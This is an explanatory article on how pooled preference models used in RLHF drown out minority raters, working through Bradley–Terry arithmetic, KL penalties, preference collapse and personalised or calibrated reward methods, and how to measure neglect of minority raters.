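# Minority raters in preference models, and personalised reasoning chains as a remedy

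## How models learn what people prefer, and where single raters drop out of the data

A preference model, or reward model, takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number that estimates how much a person will like the reply. Developers train these models on judgements from people (raters), then use the numbers to tune chatbots and other language models towards replies that score well. They usually train one model on all the raters' judgements together. Raters disagree, however, and a single shared model cannot record who disagreed with whom. Research on personalised preference models tries to restore that information.

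Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of such disagreement. Three people tell a dialogue system that they feel sad and miss spending time with their friends. All three get the same reply, which asks how long it has been since they all met up and proposes a new trip. One of them wanted company, one wanted advice and one wanted comfort, so their ratings differ. To use invented figures, the person who wanted advice might give the reply five stars, the one who wanted company four and the one who wanted comfort two. More careful rating would not remove these differences, so anyone building a preference model has to decide how to treat the two-star rating.

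### From judgements to a score

Star ratings are one common form of judgement. Fu, Pang and Kawahara at Kyoto University use the Emotional Support Conversation dataset (ESConv), which holds 1,300 conversations between help-seekers and supporters. After every two messages from the supporter, the help-seeker rated their helpfulness on a five-star scale. The other common form is a comparison, in which a person picks one of two replies. *PAIRSAT*, a model for estimating satisfaction, uses comparisons because satisfaction ratings are scarce, costly to collect and often specific to one domain. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person's three stars may be another person's four, but they do not show whether either reply was good.

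Developers often pay outside annotators to rate other people's conversations. These ratings are an indirect measure of what the user thought, and they can differ from the user's own. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examines 33 dialogues in which the user's and annotator's ratings differed by at least two points. One cause was replies that the user found too long or too short. When annotators conferred and revised their ratings, their scores moved closer to the users' scores, but agreement about which of two dialogues was better improved little.

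To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, set out the standard recipe. The preference model gives each reply a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a comforting reply scores 2.0 and the reply about the trip scores 1.0, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks the comforting reply. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

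For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater picked. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked comfort and 1.31 if the rater picked the trip, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. The formula gives the same 73% probability for comfort whether one person wavers and picks it about three times in four, or 73% of a crowd always want comfort and 27% never do.

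### From a score to a trained language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually adjust the model in two ways, which *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) groups as the "general alignment" stage.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of the output the developers want and makes each token of those examples more probable. It does this by lowering a loss, which is again the negative logarithm of each token's probability, added up over the tokens. If a target answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08.

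In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own reply, the preference model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so no reference answer is needed. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this. Alongside the language model, PPO trains a value model, which estimates at each token how much reward to expect. A token's advantage measures how far the outcome exceeded or fell short of that estimate, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable. PPO also limits how far one update can go. It divides a token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the reply, and moving the ratio further outside a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in the settings of Fu and colleagues, brings no further gain in the training objective. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has a probability of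 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further to 0.15 adds nothing.

Many small steps can still change a model a lot, for instance by leading it into odd phrasing that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. For example, if a model must choose between the words "high" and "low", and the reference gives "high" a probability of 60% while the trained model gives it 90%, the divergence is 0.23. With the penalty weight of 0.2 that Fu and colleagues use, this lowers the reward by about 0.05.

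### Predicting satisfaction and producing it

In the usual arrangement, the language model writes replies and the preference model grades them. Fu and colleagues use the same machinery to predict ratings instead. Their language model reads a conversation that already contains the supporter's reply and predicts the score the help-seeker will give. The reward is +1 if the predicted score matches the real one and −1 if it does not. Success with the three friends would mean that the model predicted the two-star rating, but the person who wanted comfort would be no better off. A developer could use such a predictor to grade a chatbot's replies or to train the chatbot, but that further step could fail in its own ways, and the Kyoto experiments measure only the prediction.

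A high rating also doesn't guarantee that a reply is good. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, found that lay evaluators rated chatbot personas as broadly similar in helpfulness and desirability, even though the personas behaved differently. When the evaluators had to look for specific behaviours, such as reinforcing the user's own reading of a situation, they agreed poorly with one another. Even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would miss such differences in behaviour.

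Fu and colleagues have their model write out intermediate reasoning steps before it gives a score, a method called chain-of-thought. The steps can influence the score because each new token depends on the text before it. For the three friends, the steps might cover what the person wanted, then what the supporter did, then whether the two fit, before the model gives a number. Two chains about the same reply can start from different wants and end at different scores, which makes them interesting for personalisation.

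Accuracy can be a misleading measure of such a predictor, because most ratings are high. Fu and colleagues count scores of 1 to 3 as low satisfaction and scores of 4 and 5 as high. Of the 6,506 rated replies they sorted by the supporter's strategy, 5,302 (81%) fall in the high class. A program that always predicted "high" would therefore be right for 81% of these replies but fail to identify any dissatisfied person.

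The F1 score shows this. For a given class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the model's "low" answers are correct) and recall (how many of the truly low ratings it finds). The program that always answers "high" gets 0.90 on the high class and 0 on the low class. Its macro F1, which averages the two classes equally, is 0.45, while its weighted F1, which weights each class by how common it is, is 0.73. The three versions of Llama-3-8B (a mid-sized open model from Meta) that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned reach weighted F1 of 0.71 to 0.76 before any reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, since their test portion may have a slightly different mix of ratings, but weighted F1 is weak evidence of skill here. The three models' macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.58 suggests that they recognise some low ratings, though not many.

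Macro F1 gives every rating class equal weight, however rare, but it doesn't do the same for people with unusual tastes. Where five stars is a common rating, such a person who gives many five-star ratings counts mostly toward that common class. To see how well a model predicts that person's ratings, a developer has to compute the score separately for them or their group, which requires knowing who gave each rating.

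### Where the rater disappears

People who collect preference data often know which rater made each choice. Dong and colleagues write each entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred reply, a rejected reply and an index for the rater. That index is lost by the time a standard preference model is ready.

A dissenting rating is often lost when several people judge the same item and the developer keeps only the majority's answer or the average. Guan and colleagues describe voting across annotators as the de facto standard in language model development. Two of the three friends gave high ratings and one gave two stars, so a vote records "high" and drops the two-star rating. An average records 3.67, which none of them gave.

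How much disagreement a majority vote discards depends on the data. Dong and colleagues studied the five most active annotators in a dataset where people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of the comparisons, and the majority's label matched each annotator's own choice only 81% to 87% of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably due to chance or inattention, but distinguishing those from stable preferences would require the same person to judge the same pair more than once.

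*FADO* (2022), a system for emotional-support conversation, also uses an average to fill in missing answers. Help-seekers who did not complete the survey have scores of −1 in the data, and the training procedure replaces each −1 with the average. If unhappy people skip surveys more often than happy ones, which seems plausible, this makes them look more content than they were.

Even if a developer skips the vote and keeps every label, deleting the rater index makes it impossible to tell which labels came from the same person. Suppose the three friends now compare the trip reply with a comforting one, and two prefer the trip reply while one prefers the comforting one. Without the index, the third friend's label looks just like noise. With the index, an analyst could see the same person repeatedly turn down practical replies and could infer a preference. Dong and colleagues could study individual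 annotators in the Reddit data only because unaggregated labels and annotator IDs were available. When Fu and colleagues sort ESConv users into groups, they treat each conversation as a separate user, so whatever their method learns about a person comes from a single conversation.

Keeping the index in the file doesn't help either if the model has no input for it. A standard preference model computes a score r(x, y) from the prompt x and the reply y. A personalised one computes r(x, y, u), where u carries information about the rater. Training the standard model minimises one loss summed over all the comparisons, so a group that supplies four fifths of the comparisons supplies four fifths of the terms. When two raters choose differently between the same two replies, no pair of scores can fit both well. Guan and colleagues write the shared target as the average of all users' personal preferences.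 If each of the three friends would certainly choose a different kind of reply, that average gives each kind a probability of one third, which doesn't match any of the friends' preferences.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage at which single raters are lost, through the reference model. Fu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit to majority behaviour, and that a reference model taken from that stage may pass the bias on, because the KL penalty keeps the trained model close to it for every user. To estimate the size of the effect with the earlier arithmetic, suppose the reference gives "high" a probability of 90%, but a help-seeker will give a low rating. If the trained model has learned to answer "low" with 90% confidence, its divergence from the reference is 1.76 and the penalty is 0.35, against a reward of 1 for being right. If the reference had already given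 "low" a probability of 60%, the penalty for the same answer would be 0.05.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea by giving majority and minority users separate reference models. Compared with ordinary PPO, this raised macro F1 for two versions of their predictor, from 0.55 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.61, but lowered it for the third, from 0.61 to 0.59. These results modestly support the diagnosis, but they come from one dataset and one random seed.

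## Why one shared preference model follows the majority

Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between two replies, A and B. Four fifths of them (the majority) pick A 90% of the time, and the other fifth (the minority raters) pick B 90% of the time. The developer then trains a pooled model, a single preference model fitted to everyone's choices with no record of who made them.

In the pooled data, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the model learns to predict a 74% chance that any rater prefers A. This corresponds to a score margin of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Separate models would have learned margins of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority.

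The pooled figure of 74% is 16 percentage points away from the majority's true probability and 64 points away from the minority's. With two groups, each group's error equals the gap between the groups (here 80 points) multiplied by the other group's share. The average loss per comparison is 0.41 for majority raters and 1.24 for minority raters. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so the pooled model does worse than that for the minority. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the 74% estimate more precise.

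When the groups are equal in size, the model follows neither. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes users who split between preferring detailed answers and concise ones. The pooled model gives both the same score. In the paper's robotics simulations, robots trained on averaged scores like these could fail to satisfy any group.

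### How a 74% preference becomes a near-certain reply

A preference of 74% still leaves room for B. Whether a chatbot ever writes B depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, and in particular on the weight of the KL penalty that holds the chatbot near its reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known formula for the policy (the trained model's probabilities over replies) that best balances score against penalty:

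policy(reply) ∝ reference(reply) × e^(score / β)

Here β is the KL weight. If A and B are the only possible replies and the reference model gives them equal chances, the odds of A over B are e^(1.05/β). With β = 1, the odds are 2.85 to 1, so the chatbot writes A 74% of the time and reproduces the pooled split. With the same preference model but β = 0.1, the odds are 2.85 to the tenth power, or about 35,000 to 1, and the chatbot almost never writes B. Without the KL penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough to make A the only reply.

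This arithmetic assumes accurate scores. Xiao and colleagues point out that real preference models often overfit their training data, and that β then also corrects the scale of the scores. The same value of β can therefore be harsher in one training run than in another.

They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and in their main example it happens without a low KL weight or a flawed preference model. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the preference odds. If the reference model gives response A a probability of 1%, a pooled preference of 74% for A raises it to just 3%. Here the collapse goes against the majority, since the policy still favours what the reference model favoured. It hurts minority raters only if the reference model leans towards the majority, as Fu and colleagues suspect it does after supervised fine-tuning.

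To see how lopsided reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated two replies per prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. The relative probability of one reply over the other was often close to 0 or 1 under the reference model, but was spread more evenly under the preference model. They suspect that length differences are part of the cause. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each extra token has a probability of one half, a reply that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely. The same opinion can also be worded in many ways, so a large imbalance between two particular texts is only weak evidence that the reference model gives an opinion low probability.

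Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, chosen so that the best policy reproduces the preference model's probabilities. A version adapted to natural text reduced the mismatch with the preference model by 29% to 41% on the two models. The remedy prevents the policy from collapsing but doesn't change the averaging in the preference model. In the two-group example, a perfect match still means writing A 74% of the time for everybody, so a minority rater who would pick B nine times in ten would get it about one time in four.

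### Strength of preference drops out

The two groups so far held their preferences equally strongly, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which one group cares much more than the other. A company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would mildly prefer other content. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most users but a serious loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

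In an example with invented numbers, let A be a reply without the grant information and B a reply with it. High-income students, who are 80% of users, have a margin of +1 and pick A 73% of the time. Low-income students have a margin of −8 and pick A about once in 3,000 choices. The pooled probability of picking A is 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.585, so the model scores A higher. But the average margin is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8, which favours B.

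The two results differ because a probability can't fall below zero. If the low-income students had a margin of only −2, the pooled probability would be 0.609. A margin of −8 lowers it to 0.585, and an even stronger preference would lower it by less than 0.0001 more. A fifth of the users can shift the pooled probability by at most 0.2, however much the choice matters to them.

It doesn't follow that the developer should average the margins instead. A margin measures how consistently someone chooses, and a person who always picks the reply with correct spelling has a large margin even if little depends on it. Reading −8 as "cares eight times as much" requires a common scale for different people's scores, and Poddar and colleagues note that two-way choices carry no information about scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related limit: no method that turns comparisons alone into one score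 per reply can recover the order of average utilities in every case, even with unlimited data. (A reply's utility is how much it is worth to a person.)

Numerical ratings could capture the missing information about how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on utility values converges to their average, so it would favour B in the grant example. This helps only to the extent that different people's ratings mean the same thing. The researchers also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring preference strength is an advantage in some settings.

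### With more than two replies, the model follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the preference model, such as a rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average probability of beating each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model flexible enough to give each reply any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

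The Borda count always ranks the reply that wins more comparisons first when there are only two, but with three or more it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. Reply B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The pooled model therefore ranks B first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives B about a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of raters prefer A. Without the comparisons involving C, the model would have ranked A first.

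The same thing can happen when the majority also has more at stake. If the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, then A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival, but the model still ranks B first. The model therefore follows the majority exactly when there are two replies, but only roughly when there are more, because it can then rank a reply that most people find acceptable above one that most people like best.

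The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a weakness of training on human feedback, though a rater would have to know roughly how others vote to exploit it.

### What the formal results prove

Two papers turn the averaging argument into theorems. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides the population into a finite number of groups, each with its own probabilities of preferring one reply to another. It measures the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance, which for a single pair of replies is the difference in probability (0.8 in the first example). The theorem concerns a group that is the farthest from some other group. It assumes that scores are a linear function of bounded features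 of the text, and that a single score function can reproduce the weighted average of the groups' probabilities. The second assumption holds for two replies but fails in the three-reply example, where no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the averages.

Under these assumptions, the policy trained on the pooled scores is worse for the group than the group's best policy, by at least some positive amount. This minimum gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. It also grows as the KL weight falls, because a weaker penalty lets the policy follow the pooled scores further.

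Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but that name is stronger than their theorem justifies. They compare each policy with one tailored to a single group, so any single policy would fall short for somebody whenever two groups want different things. They also prove that under pooling the guaranteed shortfall is larger for small and distinctive groups. The theorem doesn't rule out a single policy that serves everyone tolerably well.

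In one of their own experiments, they trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews, using artificial preference data in which 80% of the raters favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The pooled model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. A policy trained to raise the worst-off group's score produced reviews that were both positive and short, showing that the two preferences were compatible. The minority lost out because of how the pooled score weighted them.

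In another test they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users and varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, the pooled preference model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. Accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, about chance, at a ratio of two to one, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the larger group rose only to about 72%. Their overall figure at ten to one, 57%, weights the groups equally. Weighting them by size would give 69%, the same overall accuracy as with equal groups, so a developer who looked only at that number would miss the drop for the smaller group. The direction of the change fits the averaging argument, although simulated users probably disagree in more clear-cut ways than real ones.

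Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that any single Bradley–Terry model has a prediction loss above a certain floor, however flexible its score function is. They assume that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model and supplies at least some minimum share of the choices for every prompt. The floor rises with this minimum share and with the spread between the groups' average probabilities.

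In the 80/20 example, the pooled model's average loss is 0.573. A model given each rater's group would still have a loss of 0.325, because people pick their less favoured reply one time in ten. The remaining 0.248 of the pooled model's loss comes from lacking that group information. The pooled model's 74% exactly matches how the whole population votes, so the error matters only to a developer who wants to predict or serve particular people.

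Shen and colleagues respond with a mixture of several score functions. A small network sets each function's weight based on the prompt, and the system learns both the functions and the network from ordinary comparisons without rater labels. It then adjusts the weights using a few examples with extra context, such as a user's instructions. Each function's weight increases when it predicted the observed choice well. For example, if two functions start with equal weight and give the chosen reply probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the simplest setting moves their target weights to 0.9 and 0.1.

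They report that the full system does about as well as methods with much more supervision. However, two of their three training sets came from ratings of separate qualities. They turned the ratings for each quality into a set of comparisons, removed pairs that were ranked the same way on every quality, and mixed the rest. On those sets, the system therefore had to recover different criteria for judging a reply, which may be easier than recovering differences between people.

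### Keeping disagreement without knowing who disagreed

A developer can also preserve disagreement without learning anything about individual raters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of score functions and give each one a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the fraction of people who prefer A. Two functions are enough for the 80/20 example, one that scores A higher with a weight of 0.74 and one that scores B higher with a weight of 0.26.

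The method doesn't need rater identities, but several people must judge each pair, and the developer must keep the vote fractions instead of reducing them to a majority vote. Training adds one function at a time, fitting each mainly to the error left by the existing ensemble. Halpern and colleagues prove that small ensembles can be accurate, with a size that grows in proportion to one over the permitted error. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even in simple cases, so they train with a heuristic. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four functions matched the vote fractions on new prompts better than any single function that always picks one side could, and the gains levelled off at around six functions. A standard Bradley–Terry model can output 74% directly, so the comparison with one-sided functions is most relevant to training with a low KL weight,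 where the policy nearly always writes the top-scoring reply.

A calibrated model doesn't identify the minority raters, because very different mixes of raters can produce the same 74% vote. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to match the vote shares.

They also propose removing functions that disagree with the population too often, so that no part of the ensemble represents an extreme view. This can also remove functions that represent ordinary minority tastes. If every comparison looked like the 80/20 example, the function that prefers B would disagree with a random person's choice 74% of the time, against 26% for the function that prefers A. For a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the strictest cutoff their theorem covers is twice the lowest achievable rate, or 52% here. That cutoff would remove the B function and leave only the majority's view. A cutoff of three times the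 lowest rate, or 78%, would keep the B function.

Once each function has its own policy, Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use them. The system can show several replies or merge them into one, select the policy that fits a preference the user has stated, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. The random draw involves no personalisation. In the 80/20 example, it would give 74% of majority raters and 26% of minority raters the reply their group usually prefers. That is 64% of all users, while always writing A would satisfy 80%. Drawing at random preserves variety across many conversations, which is useful for brainstorming or fiction, but a person who needs one good answer may be worse off.

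### The case for pooling

Defenders of pooling can challenge three premises of the argument against it. The first is that differences between raters are real and stable preferences. The second is that the pooled model can fairly be compared with group models that have learned those preferences perfectly. The third is that a rater's own choice is the right thing to predict or satisfy.

Some disagreement is noise. If all raters share the same view and each picks A 74% of the time, the pooled figure is correct for every one of them. Among 1,000 such raters who each make three choices, about 18 will pick B every time by chance, and a personalised model could mistake them for a minority that dislikes A. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the pooled model ranks replies by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every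 reply, and that distribution isn't too unusual. The case for pooling rests on treating disagreement as noise rather than as stable preferences. This is convincing for tired or careless raters but fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions about one kind of reply vary far more than opinions about the rest.

Even when raters' preferences really differ, a developer may have too little data to replace the pooled model with accurate individual ones. If a rater picks A 65% of the time, nine points below the pooled 74%, an estimate based only on that person's choices would need 29 choices of the same kind before its expected squared error fell below the pooled model's. Few datasets come close to that, and Fu and colleagues have only one conversation per user. Halpern and colleagues raise the same problem for groups, since dividing raters finely can leave each group with too little data for reliable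 training.

Pooling is much harder to justify when a rater is far from the average. For a minority rater in the 80/20 example, who picks A only 10% of the time, an estimate from a single choice has a lower expected squared error than the pooled model (0.09 against 0.41). A majority rater would need four choices for the same to be true. Sparse data is therefore a good reason to pool people only if their differences are mild. Developers can also combine the approaches, as Poddar and colleagues do by learning from everyone's choices together and using a few from each person to adjust the scores.

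The remaining objection is that some standards shouldn't depend on the user. A chatbot should not give people instructions for making poison because they rate such instructions highly, and it should not change a medical fact to suit a reader. Evidence that personalised models are accurate can't answer this objection, because a rater's own choice may not be the right target in the first place. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a common standard on safety. They also keep their ensembles small, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

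Pooling raters' preferences is an unreliable way to enforce fixed standards, even though there is a strong argument for having them. A pooled model learns to favour whatever most raters reward, even if that is a harmful reply. Mixing safety judgements with other judgements can also make the model worse at judging safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters favoured helpful replies in half the comparisons and harmless ones in the other half, and tested preference models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, while a model trained on both kinds of data did so in 25.1%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it couldn't have replaced the pooled one. A developer who wants a standard to hold for every user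 would do better to keep safety judgements separate and personalise only the part that concerns taste.

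## How to measure whether minority raters are being neglected

A pooled model's overall accuracy can stay steady while its accuracy for a small group falls to chance, as in the simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues. To detect this, a developer has to record a rater ID with each judgement, decide who counts as a minority rater, and check the model's predictions for those people separately. The IDs can be random codes, so the developer doesn't need to store names.

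The developer also needs to know how often raters disagree with each other and how consistent each rater is. The simplest test of consistency is to show a rater some pairs of replies twice. If a rater picks their favoured reply 90% of the time, the two answers will match in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model can be expected to predict more than 90% of that rater's choices.

Dong and colleagues call the gap between this ceiling and a pooled model's accuracy "room for personalisation". In the earlier 80/20 example, the pooled model predicts reply A for everyone, so it correctly predicts 90% of the majority's choices and 10% of the minority's. The ceiling is 90% for both groups, so personalisation could raise accuracy by 80 percentage points for the minority and not at all for the majority.

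Estimating accuracy precisely for a single rater takes a lot of data. With 100 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With five, the margin is about 40 points, and the developer has little choice but to report results by group.

### Who counts as a minority

The most familiar way to divide raters is by demographic group. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds, not in average scores.

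People within each group still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each of the six groups that Ali and colleagues compared. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative therefore helps fairly little in predicting how she will rate a particular reply. Demographic groups are the right choice for checking whether a product works as well for women as for men, but a poor way to find people with unusual tastes.

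*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) identifies minority raters by their preferences, without demographic data. It uses a "support rate", which measures how common a user's preference pattern is in the training population. On DSP, a benchmark that sorts preferences into styles, a model trained with the standard Bradley–Terry loss correctly predicted about 79% of comparisons for the majority styles and 31% for the minority ones, which is worse than chance. Overall accuracy was still 72% because the minority styles supplied only about 15% of the comparisons. Models built for personalisation had similar gaps. Defining minorities this way requires enough data from each rater to identify a pattern, and someone still has to decide how rare a pattern must be to count as a minority one.

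Dong and colleagues compare each rater's choices with the majority vote and count anyone who matches it less than 50% of the time as a minority rater. This is easy to compute if several people judge the same pairs. In a small panel, however, 50% is easier to reach because a rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people all flipped coins, each would match the panel's majority 69% of the time. Leaving out the rater's own vote lowers that figure to 50%.

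An average over all comparisons can also hide a disagreement about one important subject. If the low-income students in the Pell Grant example agreed with other users about nearly everything except the grant, they would match the majority vote most of the time and never count as a minority.

Fu and colleagues count users as minority raters if they don't give mostly high scores. This rule works even when every conversation is different and only one person rates each reply, so there is no majority vote to compare with. The definitions can classify the same person differently. Someone who ranks replies as everyone else does, but gives two stars where others give four, is a minority rater under the score rule and a typical one under the majority-vote rule.

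### The Kyoto rule and a program that always predicts "high"

The Kyoto team applied their rule to the emotional-support conversations in ESConv. Under the rule, a user belongs to the majority if more than 60% of their scores are 4 or 5, and to the minority otherwise. This puts 81.4% of conversations in the majority and 18.6% in the minority. Fu and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic because there is no accepted way to divide users.

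By their counts, the program from earlier that always predicts "high" does far worse for the minority than its overall accuracy suggests.

| Group | Rated turns | High scores (4 or 5) | Accuracy of always predicting "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5,268 | 4,846 | 92.0% |
| Minority | 1,238 | 456 | 36.8% |
| All users | 6,506 | 5,302 | 81.5% |

The minority supplies 19% of the scores but 65% of the low ones, which are the ones that the program gets wrong.

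Part of the gap between the groups comes from the rule that sorts help-seekers into them. Suppose all help-seekers were alike, each giving five scores, which is roughly the average here, and giving a high score 81.5% of the time. By chance alone, 23% of them would give three or fewer high scores and land in the minority. The program would then correctly predict about 89% of the majority's scores and 56% of the minority's.

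The real gap is wider than chance alone would produce, so low scores do cluster in particular conversations. But the data can't show whether a harsh rater or a poor supporter is responsible, because Fu and colleagues treat each conversation as a separate user. To remove the effect of chance, a developer can use half of each user's scores to sort users into two groups, then test the model on the other half. If everyone were alike, the model would then be right 81.5% of the time in both groups. Five scores per person are very few to split, so this works better with raters who return often.

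A gap between groups is evidence of neglect only if it exceeds the gap a trivial predictor would show. Before any group-specific training, the plain fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had a macro F1 of 0.53 for majority users and 0.32 for minority users in the validation data. Always predicting "high" gives 0.48 and 0.27 on the full counts. The gap is 0.21 in both cases, so the model's gap is no larger than the one the grouping rule creates for a predictor with no skill.

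It is also doubtful that this minority has different preferences. Fu and colleagues divide the supporters' strategies into cognition-oriented ones, which include questions, suggestions and information, and emotion-oriented ones, which include reassurance and reflecting the person's feelings. Both groups gave high scores to emotion-oriented turns more often. Majority users gave high scores to 94% of emotion-oriented turns and 91% of cognition-oriented ones, and minority users to 44% and 33%.

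Fu and colleagues cite the larger difference in the minority (11 points against 3) as a reason for personalised modelling. However, the majority's scores are so close to 100% that they can't rise much. Comparing odds avoids this problem. Emotion-oriented support multiplies the odds of a high score by about 1.5 in the majority and 1.6 in the minority, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

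This minority therefore differs more in how harshly it scores than in what it prefers. A model that predicts ratings has to account for the harshness, but adjusting each rater's predictions by a fixed amount might be enough. Knowing which group a person belongs to would do little to help a chatbot choose between comforting them and giving advice. These results are averages over two broad types of strategy, so some minority users may well prefer advice, but the 60% rule doesn't identify them.

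### How much raters disagree

Before building a personalised model, a developer should check whether the data contain enough disagreement to learn from. Dong and colleagues call a comparison controversial if any user differs from the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users differ from the majority. They applied these measures to three datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Controversial | Highly controversial | Each rater's match with the majority vote |
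|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 53,000 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 179,000 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 333,000 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on nearly every comparison. Because they form no stable majority, however, no user's agreement with the majority vote falls below 50%, and none counts as a minority under the majority-vote definition.

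In Personal-LLM, eight existing preference models stand in for users. Most comparisons are controversial, but usually because only one or two of the eight models differ from the rest. One simulated user matches the majority vote only 33% of the time, which makes Personal-LLM the only one of the three datasets with a clear minority by Dong and colleagues' definition. In TL;DR, the Reddit summaries discussed earlier, all five annotators mostly agree with the majority.

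The simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. Nobody knows how consistent the TL;DR annotators are, because the data contain no repeated judgements. By analogy with surveys, Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. Results on simulated users may therefore overstate what personalisation can achieve with people.

Human raters often disagree, though the figures are hard to compare. Ali and colleagues collected judgements from about three raters on each of 1,761 prompts with replies. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of as little as one point on the five-point scale. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) reports disagreement on 39% of examples in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 comparisons, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs of replies and three to five helpfulness ratings per sample.

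The share of items with some disagreement can rise a lot simply because more people rate each item. If each rater independently gives the less common answer 10% of the time, two raters will disagree on 18% of items, while five will show some disagreement on 41%. Developers comparing datasets should use the rate at which two randomly chosen raters disagree, or a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha that corrects for chance.

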